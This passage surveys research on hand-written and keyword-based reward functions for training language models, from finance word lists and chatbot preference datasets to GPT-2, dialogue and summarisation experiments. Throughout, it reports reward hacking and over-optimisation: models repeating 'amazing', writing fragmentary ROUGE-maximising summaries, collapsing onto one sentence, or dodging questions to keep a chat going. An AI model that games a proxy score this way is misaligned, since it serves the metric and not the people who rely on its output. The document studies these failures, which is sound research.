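Loughran and McDonald wrote a list of 2,337 negative words for finance and compared it and the Harvard list with share returns over the four days from each report's filing. A higher proportion of words from the finance list was associated with lower returns, while the Harvard list showed no significant relation. When they gave less weight to repeated words and to words that appear in most reports, the two lists performed about equally. This is weaker evidence about quality than the film reviews provide, because share returns are only an indirect measure of a reader's judgement and even the best regression explained less than 3% of their variation. Both sets of evidence do indicate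 that raw counts are a poor way to use a word list.

Positive words did worse than negative ones. Loughran and McDonald considered only 353 positive words usable, because companies often put bad news in positive terms, as in "did not benefit", but rarely put good news in negative terms. They ignored any positive word with a negation in the three words before it. Even so, the proportion of positive words had no significant relation to returns, and the weighted version was associated with slightly *lower* returns. In company reports, at least, rewarding positive words would be harder to justify than penalizing negative ones.

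Loughran and McDonald also chose not to let the data pick a short list of the most predictive words, because managers who learned that certain words hurt the share price would avoid them, and the list would stop working. They hoped that a long list would be harder to avoid. All the accuracies in this section come from text by writers who weren't trying to score well on the list. A model under reinforcement learning is more like a manager who has seen the list, except that the training procedure adjusts the model's word choice, so a list that is accurate before training may not be accurate afterwards.

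### Liking a film and writing a good review

The film and product experiments also test an easier task than judging the quality of writing. Their labels record whether the reviewer liked the film or product, and "boring" in a film review usually reports that opinion directly. The labels don't measure whether the review itself is clear, accurate or enjoyable, and a savage review of a dull film can be a pleasure to read. When a model writes "this exciting museum", the word describes the museum, and a reader may still find the sentence flat. Such words are therefore a weaker guide to the quality of writing than to the reviewer's opinion, so 64% is probably a generous estimate of how often Student 2's list would pick the better-written of two texts.

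### What predicts people's choices between chatbot replies

In more recent datasets, people compare replies from language models, which is closer to the judgement a developer wants. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation. The researchers computed twelve features from each reply's text, including its length, its similarity to the prompt, a rule-based score for positive sentiment, and counts of stock phrases for caution, praise and refusal.

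Which model wrote a reply and where it appeared on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Length had the strongest association, with ratings 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation increase. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.7 points, while refusal phrases were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower. Caution phrases made almost no difference.

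Reward training compares several replies from a single model, so a reward function can't benefit from differences between models. In PRISM's later turns, people similarly rated two replies from the same model. Weights fitted to the opening replies picked the preferred one in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, where chance is 50%. Those weights covered twelve features and were based on thousands of human ratings, which is much more information than a hand-written word list uses.

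Chen and colleagues also checked whether their features measured the intended qualities. Participants had rated the reply they chose for safety, range of viewpoints and other attributes. Phrases that signal several viewpoints were weakly associated with higher ratings for range of viewpoints (a standardised coefficient of 0.08). Caution phrases had no association with perceived safety (−0.01), and the density of numbers and capitalised words had almost none with perceived factuality (0.01). Longer replies seemed more factual to readers whether or not they were. As the students found with film reviews, a phrase can look like an obvious sign of a quality and still be nearly useless for detecting it.

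In another small test in the study, the researchers wrote rules, with allowance for negation, to find participants' comments asking for shorter or longer replies. An independent person then read a sample of the comments. About three quarters of the comments flagged by the rules were real requests, but the rules found only about a fifth of all such requests, though the margins of error were wide. Even for a request this concrete, most people didn't use the expected words. Some asked indirectly, for example by requesting more examples.

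In a study of French votes, more varied vocabulary was associated with winning, which counts against repeating a favoured word. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a government-backed site where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was by the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. An answer one standard deviation more varied than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning, with other features and the identity of the models held constant. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Bold type had a smaller association, of 11%.

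A count reward instead pushes towards less varied vocabulary. The museum reply that repeats "exciting" has eleven words, only seven of them distinct. But the French result is a correlation, and Zilinskas and colleagues caution that varied vocabulary may partly reflect specific, technical content. With the models' identities and the formatting already included, adding length and language features raised accuracy only from 63.5% to 64.2%, measured on the same votes the researchers had used to fit the statistical model.

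Cheerfulness seems to have a small effect on which replies people prefer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the replies people chose were slightly more often joyful or loving in tone than those they rejected, and that sentiment, politeness and length each had only limited influence. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) extracted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site now called LMArena, and found that they leaned strongly towards clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness. The site's many technical questions partly explain this, but a list of lively adjectives wouldn't detect any of these four qualities.

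Low accuracy is partly due to people being inconsistent and disagreeing with each other, so a fairer test compares simple features with a reward model fitted to the same choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on seven datasets. It used a small network to describe the difference between two replies with about four of 32 learned features, and a language model to put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". On average, predictions from these features had an AUC of 0.672, while the reward model reached 0.766. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The features thus captured roughly two thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance, which supports using interpretable scores in general. It is weaker support for keywords,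 because these features are concepts learned from the data, and detecting "gives a direct answer" requires more than a string search. The comparison also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where correctness might have outweighed style.

The same feature can help a reply in one dataset and hurt it in another, which is the hardest finding to reconcile with a fixed word list. Of these features, an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis is probably the closest to what someone who rewards "exciting" wants. LMArena's voters strongly preferred this tone. In PRISM, it had the largest effect of the features the researchers compared across datasets, and the effect was negative. Flippant jokes raised a reply's chances on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, a dataset of annotators' choices between assistant replies.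 A developer who sets the weight for "exciting" by hand has to make it either positive or negative for all of these readers.

Even a strong association between a word and human preferences in one dataset may not justify giving that word a weight. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward function that deducted points for "sustainable" because of this result would also penalise the word in an answer about how to insulate a house.

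## Experiments that train models to produce or avoid chosen words

A word that is more common in better texts before training may no longer indicate quality once a model is rewarded for using it. The experiment closest to the exciting/boring example is by Khalifa and colleagues, who rewarded the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for writing "amazing". The model wrote 25 tokens at a time without a prompt, and each text earned one point if it contained the word.

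They repeated this with eight other words: "US", "China", "Canada", "Paris", "restaurant", "amusing", "Vampire" and "Wikileaks". Four more experiments gave the point for any word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. In another four, a classifier gave the point when it classified the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait. Of the 17 experiments in total, the 13 with words or word lists all use presence rewards.

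### The training methods

The simplest method, REINFORCE, samples texts from the policy and raises each text's probability in proportion to its reward. It has no KL penalty.

Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with a KL-penalty method that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019. The penalty's weight, β, starts at 0.2, and the software then adjusts it to steer the divergence from GPT-2 towards a target of 6. That target is close to 6.9, the divergence that comes from always including "amazing" when the word's base rate is 1 in 1,000.

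Their own method, distribution matching, aims directly at GPT-2 restricted to texts that contain the word. A sampled text x without the word has no effect on the policy. A text with the word gets the weight

a(x) / π(x)

where a(x) is GPT-2's original probability for the text and π(x) is the current policy's. (In practice the texts come from a recent copy of the policy, and the software divides by that copy's probability.) If the policy starts to write one sentence ten times as often, the weight of that sentence falls to a tenth, which gives other acceptable sentences a chance to catch up. Under REINFORCE, by contrast, a sentence earns the same point however often the policy has already written it.

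The researchers tracked how often the texts earned the point, how far the policy had moved from GPT-2, and how varied the texts were. They measured variety within a text by its share of distinct words, and variety across texts by how many word sequences the texts had in common. Averaged over the 17 experiments, the results were:

| Method | Earning the point | Distance from GPT-2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
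| Reward alone (REINFORCE) | Reaches its maximum very early | Very large | Low within and across texts |
| KL penalty | Slightly more often than distribution matching | Larger than distribution matching | Lower than distribution matching |
| Distribution matching | Rises smoothly but stays below 100% | Smallest | Highest overall |

Training with the KL penalty was also much less stable. The comparison somewhat favours distribution matching, because it used 2,048 texts per update and the KL-penalty method used 256.

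### What the models wrote

For each word, Khalifa and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen texts per method. The table shows how many of the eight contained the rewarded word. Eight texts are too few for a reliable percentage, but the differences are large.

| Method | "amazing" | "amusing" | "Wikileaks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| KL penalty | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Distribution matching | 6 | 6 | 8 |

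Training on the reward alone earned the maximum score and produced the worst writing. A typical text for "amazing" includes "It's amazing! It's amazing! So amazing!!" and continues that way to the end. One text for "amusing" begins "I am amused by the amusing, amusing, amusing", and several others switch to repeating "hilarious" or "absurd".

With the KL penalty, the "amazing" texts look like ordinary web writing. One praises "the amazing and talented team at Google", and another says that a newspaper is going to do something amazing with its election coverage. Distribution matching also produced mostly ordinary sentences, but some didn't make sense. One text gets the same reward as a sincere compliment, although it warns that the world's largest nuclear plant could be a disaster waiting to happen and then continues "This amazing discovery reveals".

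Training with the KL penalty failed on "Wikileaks" partly because the word is rare. GPT-2 originally used it in about 8 texts per 100,000, so at first only about one in fifty batches of 256 texts would contain it, and the other batches would provide no training signal for writing it. But "amusing" was about as rare, and the model trained with the same method learned to produce it, so chance early in training may explain the difference.

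### Repetition without a reward for repeating

A presence reward gives no extra credit for a second "amazing". The most likely reason that models trained on reward alone still repeat the word is that REINFORCE gives every token in a rewarded text the same upward push. This makes "amazing" more likely wherever it has occurred, and a higher probability at each position raises the average score until the word is certain to appear somewhere. If a model chose each of 25 tokens independently, it would need to give the word a probability of about 17% at every position to include it in 99% of texts, and it would then use the word about four times per text. A policy that always wrote the word exactly once would score only slightly higher.

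Rewarding a word also makes the model use other, unrewarded words more often. When the rewarded word was "Canada", the model overused "oil", writing "Canada is not oil" followed by a long run of "oil oil oil". Rewarding "restaurant" produced strings of "Italian", "pizza" and "Mexican". Presumably, these words appeared in rewarded texts early in training, and the updates reinforced them along with the rewarded word.

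GRPO might stop this growing repetition earlier. In the plain form of REINFORCE that Korbak and colleagues describe, a text containing the word is reinforced at full strength even if every other text contains it too. GRPO compares replies within a group, so it makes no reward-driven update when all of them contain the word. If Khalifa and colleagues used the plain form, their samples may exaggerate how repetitive a model would become under current software.

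Another version of the reward was meant to favour fluency as well. A text containing the word earned its probability under the original GPT-2 instead of one point, and a text without it earned nothing. The highest-scoring policy under such a reward writes only the most probable text that contains the word. With "restaurant", all 10,000 sampled texts were the same fragment of a web form about whether the restaurant was open and accepted credit cards. With "amusing" and "Wikileaks", none of the eight printed texts contained the word.

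### Why the KL penalty can fail to keep variety

The experiment with the "very positive" classifier showed the loss of variety more clearly. When the model was trained on the reward alone, one text read "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". With the KL penalty, the sentences were grammatical, but "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples. Another line of newspaper promotion made up 3,560 more, bringing the two to about 80% of the output. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar loss of variety under the KL penalty in 5 of the 17 experiments.

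This result contradicts the formula for the best policy, under which all very positive texts keep the relative probabilities they had in GPT-2. Under that formula, the journalism sentence could make up 44% of the output only if it had already made up at least 44% of GPT-2's very positive texts, which is hard to believe. Training therefore ended at a policy that scored lower on the training objective than the best policy would.

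But the loss in score can be small. Suppose a policy keeps only some of the texts that the optimal policy would write, in the right proportions, and that these texts have a total probability of c under the optimal policy. Its KL divergence from the optimum is log(1/c), so its objective is lower by

β · log(1/c)

At β = 0.1, a policy that has lost 99% of the optimal distribution scores only 0.46 points below the optimum. Producing the rewarded word or label adds a full point, so training pushes the policy much more strongly toward producing it than toward recovering the missing texts.

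Steering towards a fixed divergence may make the loss of variety worse. Suppose GPT-2 already wrote very positive texts one time in ten (an assumed figure). Always writing them would then require a divergence of only 2.3, so the software would keep lowering β to bring the divergence up towards 6. A policy could reach 6 by keeping only 2.5% of the very positive texts. Always including "amazing" requires a divergence of 6.9, which is above the target, so the software wouldn't keep lowering β. This could explain why the "amazing" texts stayed varied while the "very positive" ones didn't.

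Distribution matching avoids this by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction. It averages log(t(x)/π(x)) over texts drawn from the target distribution t, whereas the KL-penalty objective averages log(π(x)/t(x)) over texts drawn from the policy π. The first average grows without limit if the policy's probability for any acceptable text falls towards zero, so distribution matching heavily penalises dropping acceptable texts.

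### Why distribution matching misses the word

The same choice of direction means that distribution matching only lightly penalizes texts without the word. A policy that follows the target perfectly 80% of the time and writes texts without the word the other 20% has a divergence from the target of only log(1/0.8), or 0.22. This fits the samples, which were varied but sometimes lacked "amazing".

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning caused the shortfall. They had GPT-2 write a million texts and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They set aside 500 of these and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 to imitate the rest. At the point in training when this copy best predicted the 500 unseen texts, only 56% of the texts it wrote contained the word. Further training raised that share, but by then the model was starting to memorise its training examples.

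The task "write as before, but always include this word" is therefore hard to teach to a small model even apart from the difficulties of reinforcement learning, at least with about 4,100 examples. More examples might have raised the 56%. The base rates are also uncertain. The 4,600 in a million found in this experiment is more than four times the 1 in 1,000 that the researchers give elsewhere, and Korbak and colleagues give 1 in 10,000 for the same word.

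### A second set of experiments

Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on six tasks with the same small GPT-2 model. Two tasks rewarded single words ("amazing" and "WikiLeaks"), two used word lists, and two used sentiment classifiers. Models trained on reward alone again learned quickly to earn it, but they moved far from the original GPT-2 and their output became less varied. Adding a KL penalty kept them closer to GPT-2, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. These results support the first study's findings, though two of the researchers, Elsahar and Dymetman, worked on both studies.

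The new experiments show that distribution matching depends heavily on batch size. With 256 texts per update, the original version never got "amazing" into half its texts. Korbak and colleagues then added a baseline, which subtracts a value from each text's weight so that the weights average zero, much as GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. With the baseline and the same batch size, the model reached 50% after about a million sampled texts. With 2,048 texts per update, it needed four million. Getting varied text that includes a particular word therefore takes far more than a ten-line reward function.

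Neither group asked people to rate the texts from the single-word experiments, so the experiments don't measure how much "amazing" changed readers' opinions. Readers would obviously reject "It's amazing! It's amazing!", but ratings would be useful for finding out whether they liked the grammatical texts from the KL-penalty method more or less than GPT-2's original ones.

GPT-2 is also very small and old by current standards. The one-billion-parameter model in Prime Intellect's 2026 keyword experiment was more than eight times as large. GPT-2 had no training in following instructions, and it wrote without a prompt. A chatbot that answers prompts would be less likely to collapse into one sentence for everything, because the KL penalty compares the trained model with the original separately for each prompt, and an appeal for journalism would be a very improbable answer to a question about a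 railway museum. The chatbot could still give nearly the same museum answer every time, since the penalty for dropping other acceptable answers follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the model's size.

### Setting a share instead of rewarding every use

Someone who rewards a model for using the word "exciting" probably doesn't want it in every reply. A reward that scores texts individually can't directly set how often the word should appear, say in 5% of replies. In distribution matching, the target can specify what share of all texts should have a feature.

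Khalifa and colleagues tested targets for how often a feature should appear in a model's output, using a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 7% of the biographies the model generated were about women, according to a rule that counted pronouns. With a target of 50%, further training raised the share to about 36%. In another experiment, they used word lists to detect four fields of work and set a target for each.

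| Field | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The sports result shows that the method can make listed words rarer without removing them. A simple reward deduction for "boring" is cruder because, at low β, it almost eliminates the word even where it is the right one.

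The texts only had to satisfy the rules. The sports list included "player" and "trainer", and the science list included "student". In an experiment that combined the business list with the target for women, one biography described an "american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and continued "he is also a journalist". "Journalist" is on the business list, so the text met the business requirement despite contradicting itself.

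### Discouraging dull conversation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) addressed the problem of boring replies. Chatbots trained on film subtitles often answered "I don't know" whatever the user said. This reply suits almost any question but gives the other speaker little to respond to.

The researchers wrote a list of eight dull replies, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". They didn't search the chatbot's output for these strings. For each turn it produced, they asked how likely the original chatbot was to answer that turn with one of the listed replies, and they rewarded turns for which this was unlikely:

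r₁ = −(1/8) · sum over the eight replies s of [ (1/Nₛ) · log p(s | turn) ]

Here p(s | turn) is the original chatbot's probability of answering the turn with s, and Nₛ is the number of tokens in s. Dividing by Nₛ stops long replies from dominating the sum. If the tokens in the listed replies typically have probability 0.5 after one turn and 0.1 after another, the rewards for the two turns are 0.69 and 2.30.

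Because this score comes from a language model, it can reflect more than the exact replies on the list. Li, Monroe and colleagues expected that a turn that made the listed replies unlikely would also make similar dull replies unlikely. A string search for "boring" does not detect "dull" or "tedious". However, the reward needs a trained model, so it lacks the simplicity and transparency that make keyword rewards attractive.

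They combined r₁ with two other rewards:

- **New information (r₂).** This is the negative logarithm of the similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns, which the researchers computed from the network's numerical representations of them. A speaker who repeats the same point earns less.
- **Coherence (r₃).** This is the log probability per token of the turn given the two before it, plus the log probability per token of the previous turn given the new one. It favours turns that fit the conversation.

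The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃, so half the weight went to coherence. In the example above, the difference between the two values of r₁ would change the total by 0.40. Two copies of the chatbot then talked to each other, at first for two turns and later for up to five. Training reinforced the turns that led to higher total reward.

Human judges compared the resulting model with a chatbot trained only for coherence. Three judges assessed each of 500 single replies and 200 five-turn conversations.

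| Judges' question | New chatbot better | Coherence-only chatbot better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The large preference in comparisons of whole conversations shows that hand-written rewards can improve something people care about. Single replies hardly improved in general quality, even though judges found them much easier to answer. The comparison changed several things at once, including the reward for new information and the practice conversations, so it doesn't show how much the list of dull replies contributed.

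Simulated conversations also lasted longer before becoming dull or repetitive, averaging 4.48 turns against 3.40 for the coherence-only chatbot. This is weaker evidence than the human judgements because the test counted a conversation as over when a chatbot used one of eight dull phrases or largely repeated itself, and training had discouraged much the same behaviour.

In the sample replies, the chatbot often made itself easier to answer by ending with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" When asked "What's your full name?", it replied "What's yours?", which keeps the conversation going without answering the question.

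One sample conversation still ended with "I don't know what you are talking about", a reply from the list. In another, the same reply appeared on the fifth turn instead of the fourth. The reward allowed this because r₁ measures whether a turn is likely to provoke a dull reply, not whether the turn is itself on the list.

The penalty for repetition similarly missed longer loops. In one conversation, the two chatbots kept asking each other's name and age, and both claimed to be a twelve-year-old called Daniel. Each speaker took three different turns before repeating one, so comparing consecutive turns didn't detect the loop. Li, Monroe and colleagues attributed such loops to the short conversation history their system considered. They also concluded that no reward they wrote by hand could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that "ideally the system would instead receive real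 rewards from humans".

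## Experiments with richer hand-written scores

The exciting/boring reward may fail because it depends on so little of the text, or because no hand-written rule can capture good writing. If the first reason is the only one, a richer formula should fix the problem. Researchers have trained models on several such formulas, with results that range from unreadable summaries to benchmark scores close to those from learned reward models.

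### Counting overlap with a human summary

ROUGE is a family of scores for machine-written summaries. Each one measures how much a summary has in common with a reference summary, usually written by a person:

ROUGE = 2 × shared items / (items in the summary + items in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L counts shared single words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. A ROUGE reward is therefore like a keyword reward with a new word list for every article. This is much better than a fixed list, because the reference contains the facts that a person thought worth reporting.

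Suppose the reference is "The museum opens at ten and closes at five."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opens at five and closes at ten." | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| "The museum opens at. And closes at." | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| "Visitors can come between ten and five." | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The only true and complete summary ranks last on all three scores. The summary that leaves out the hours scores highest of the three under ROUGE-L.

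Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with a human summary. One version learned only to predict the next word of the human summaries. A second version started from the first and trained on ROUGE-L alone. At each step it generated one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word, and the update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L. A third version combined the ROUGE-L reward with continued next-word training, which pulls the model towards text that people wrote, much as a KL penalty pulls a model towards an earlier version of itself.

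Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. These ratings played no part in the training.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. Even the ratings for relevance fell, although relevance meant how well a summary captured the important parts of the article, which is roughly what overlap with a human summary should measure. For example, the model's summary of a Formula 1 report begins with sentences copied almost word for word from the article and ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' readable summaries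 of the same article scored 42 and 44.

The combined version's results suggest that a crude score can help when something else keeps the text fluent. Its ratings were slightly better than those of next-word training, though Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error. Its summaries could still be inaccurate. The one of the Formula 1 report calls Jenson Button, who never started the race, somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

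When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward, they got a different problem. The summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Repetition may also have been a problem, but it would be hard to see in these results because the software blocked any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary. Other researchers soon took the readability problem for granted. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the combined training to protect readability, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because it read so badly.

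### Rewarding the habits of good conversation

A chatbot has no reference text to match, so its designers have to decide what a good conversation looks like. The earlier experiment that discouraged dull replies did this with three terms. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used seven, drawing partly on the psychology of conversation:

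- **Questions.** The bot earns 0.5 for a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and another 0.5 for a question mark.
- **Laughter.** The bot earns a point for each "ha" in the user's answer.
- **Sentiment.** A neural network predicts which emojis suit the user's answer, and hand-set weights turn them into a score for positive feeling. A separate term rewards conversations whose happiest moment comes after their unhappiest.
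- **Engagement.** One term counts the words the user types, and another counts the turns in the conversation.
- **Similarity.** A second neural network measures how close the bot's reply is in meaning to the user's message.

The total was a weighted sum, with every weight between 0.12 and 0.16. The question term is a keyword reward in the strict sense, because the bot can raise it by writing a question mark. The laughter term also counts a keyword, "ha", but in the person's text, so the bot has to get the person to write it.

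The bots learned from about 14,000 stored exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. New people then talked to them and rated them on five seven-point scales. A bot trained without a KL penalty asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed. One of its replies begins "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Bots trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences, became polite and cheerful, and received higher ratings. But according to a footnote, they did no better on quality than the model before reward training, although they drew more positive reactions from users.

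In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with three times as much data. They wrote about 30 candidate scores and trained only on those that matched users' upvotes and downvotes in the stored conversations, which ruled out conversation length. The table gives the sum of the five ratings (maximum 35) for bots that each trained on a single reward with a KL penalty.

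| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | not listed | 16.03 |
| Bot avoids repeating itself | not tested | 15.48 |
| Bot shares words with the user's message | not tested | 14.60 |
| Users' own votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's positive sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Bot asks questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Bot's reply is close in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
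| Bot's own positive sentiment | not tested | 12.05 |

Most of these differences are within the margins of error, which are about two points either way. The exception is the last row, which is the closest of the nine to rewarding "exciting". Its gap from the untrained bot is larger than the margins of error. Positive sentiment had passed the test against users' votes, so in the stored conversations it tended to accompany replies that people liked. After training, the bot was more positive, and its ratings for empathy were about the same as the untrained bot's, but its rating for diversity fell from 4.05 to 1.88.

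The rewards may not be the only reason the bots did poorly. Even the bot trained on users' own votes did worse than the untrained one, which suggests that learning from a small stock of old conversations can itself make a bot worse. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots settled on a narrow range of replies that had scored well in the data. They also concede that their set of rewards "proved insufficient" to raise human ratings and probably didn't cover what makes a conversation good.

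### A reward built from length, repetition and relevance

The best case for hand-written rules comes from *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024). Kim and Seo tried to reproduce the effect of a learned reward model with a formula anyone could read, to find out what such models reward. They built the formula one part at a time, multiplying the parts together.

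The experiments start with length because reward models are known to favour longer replies. A reply earns its number of words divided by 100, whatever the words are.

The second part is the share of the reply's three-word sequences that are distinct. If a reply has N words, it has N − 2 such sequences, and if U of them are distinct, the product of the first two parts is

(N / 100) × U / (N − 2)

For all but the shortest replies, this is close to U/100, so the formula in effect gives credit for a three-word sequence only the first time it appears. Repeating "exciting" a hundred times scores about 0.01. But the reply about the railway museum with "exciting trains, exciting engines, exciting carriages" gets no deduction, because none of its nine three-word sequences occurs twice.

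The third part of the reward is a relevance score. Contriever, a neural network for searching documents, turns the question and the reply into lists of numbers, and the score is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because the reward multiplies its parts together, padding a reply to make it 10% longer raises the reward only if it lowers the relevance score by less than about 9%.

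The last part is a separate rule for closed questions, such as how many films there are in a series. Longer answers to these questions are not better, so the formula drops length and compares the reply with a reference answer, again using Contriever. It keeps the repetition term. GPT-4 sorted the questions into open and closed, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of the 100 decisions they checked.

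Kim and Seo trained 7-billion-parameter models on each version for up to 5,000 steps, with a KL penalty. Every 500 steps, they had a judge score the model's answers to 805 test prompts to see whether its score rose along with the formula's. When the formula rewarded only length, the judge's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training, while the length reward kept climbing. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy keeps improving after the thing it stands for has begun to get worse. An earlier study that found length alone effective trained for at most 400 steps, which would have been too few to see the fall.

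| Reward | Rank correlation with the judge, first dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full reward | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These correlations compare the two scores across about ten checkpoints of a training run. Any two curves that both rise steadily will have a rank correlation near 1, so a figure of 0.99 doesn't show that the formula ranks individual replies as the judge does. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer can pick the better of two replies, the full reward was right 59.5% of the time and the judge 85.1%. The version with length, repetition and relevance was right 45.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, yet training on it still raised the judge's score.

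The benchmark results are nevertheless impressive. The first four rewards below are learned reward models that anyone can download.

| Reward used in training | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 15.9 | 3.9 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 59.4 | 19.6 | 3.8 |
| OpenAssistant | 61.3 | 19.1 | 3.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 73.8 | 28.0 | 4.2 |
| StarlingRM-34B (the judge) | 79.4 | 29.1 | 4.3 |
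| Length | 67.5 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| Length × repetition | 71.9 | 20.3 | 3.9 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 71.9 | 23.2 | 4.0 |
| Full reward | 76.9 | 23.4 | 4.4 |

Vicuna-Bench and AlpacaEval scores are the percentage of comparisons won against a fixed opponent, and MT-Bench scores are out of ten. The full reward beat the two weaker reward models on all three benchmarks. It also beat UltraRM-13B on Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench, but both are small. Vicuna-Bench has 80 questions, so a lead of 3.1 points amounts to two or three questions. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions, the full reward scored 4.6 points below UltraRM-13B.

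### What the formula borrows from learned models

The judge in these experiments was StarlingRM-34B, a learned reward model trained on preferences expressed by AI systems. Kim and Seo acknowledge that it may not reflect true quality. They also added parts to the formula until the judge's score rose steadily on the same 805 prompts that make up AlpacaEval. Although the formula contains no learned preferences, they chose its parts using a learned reward model's scores.

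GPT-4 judged the outputs on all three benchmarks, and no people rated them. Automated judges also tend to favour long answers. On Vicuna-Bench, the model trained on length alone won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model it started from, even though its answers were nearly three times as long and much more repetitive.

The problem is clearer on the second dataset, where length times repetition won 41.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 23.2% before reward training. It beat both UltraRM-13B (34.1%) and the full reward (37.2%), even though it uses no neural network and doesn't depend on the question. It seems more likely that the benchmark was too easy to score well on than that counting distinct three-word sequences measures helpfulness better than a reward model with 13 billion parameters.

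A test of short, constrained tasks supports this reading. The researchers used ROUGE-L to compare the models' answers with reference answers. The score fell from 34.9 to 13.1 after training on length times repetition, but stayed at 34.9 with the full reward. Some of the fall is mechanical, because a correct one-word answer inside a 40-word reply scores only 5 out of 100, but the longer reply is still worse for someone who asked for one word. Asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the model trained without the rule for closed questions produced a long list that included "honoring" and "praising". The model trained on the full reward gave "denigrating, disparaging, belittling". Training on StarlingRM-34B, a learned reward model, also led to a low score of 17.3, so the hand-written reward was clearly better than the learned one on this test.

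That advantage depended on GPT-4, which sorted the questions into open and closed groups. When the researchers assigned questions to the groups at random, the score dropped to 28.4. The relevance scores also came from a neural network, Contriever, and closed questions needed reference answers. Kim and Seo removed the need to collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, but they still relied on neural networks to judge what a reply is about and what kind of answer a question calls for, which a word count can't do.

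The formula does not check facts in answers to open questions. In one sample, the model trained on the full reward said that turkeys became a symbol of abundance because they were believed to have "migrated to the New World in great numbers", but turkeys are native to North America. Learned reward models don't guarantee good answers either. The model trained with UltraRM-13B advised someone who had an hour a day to practice a language to pretend not to understand when people spoke to them.

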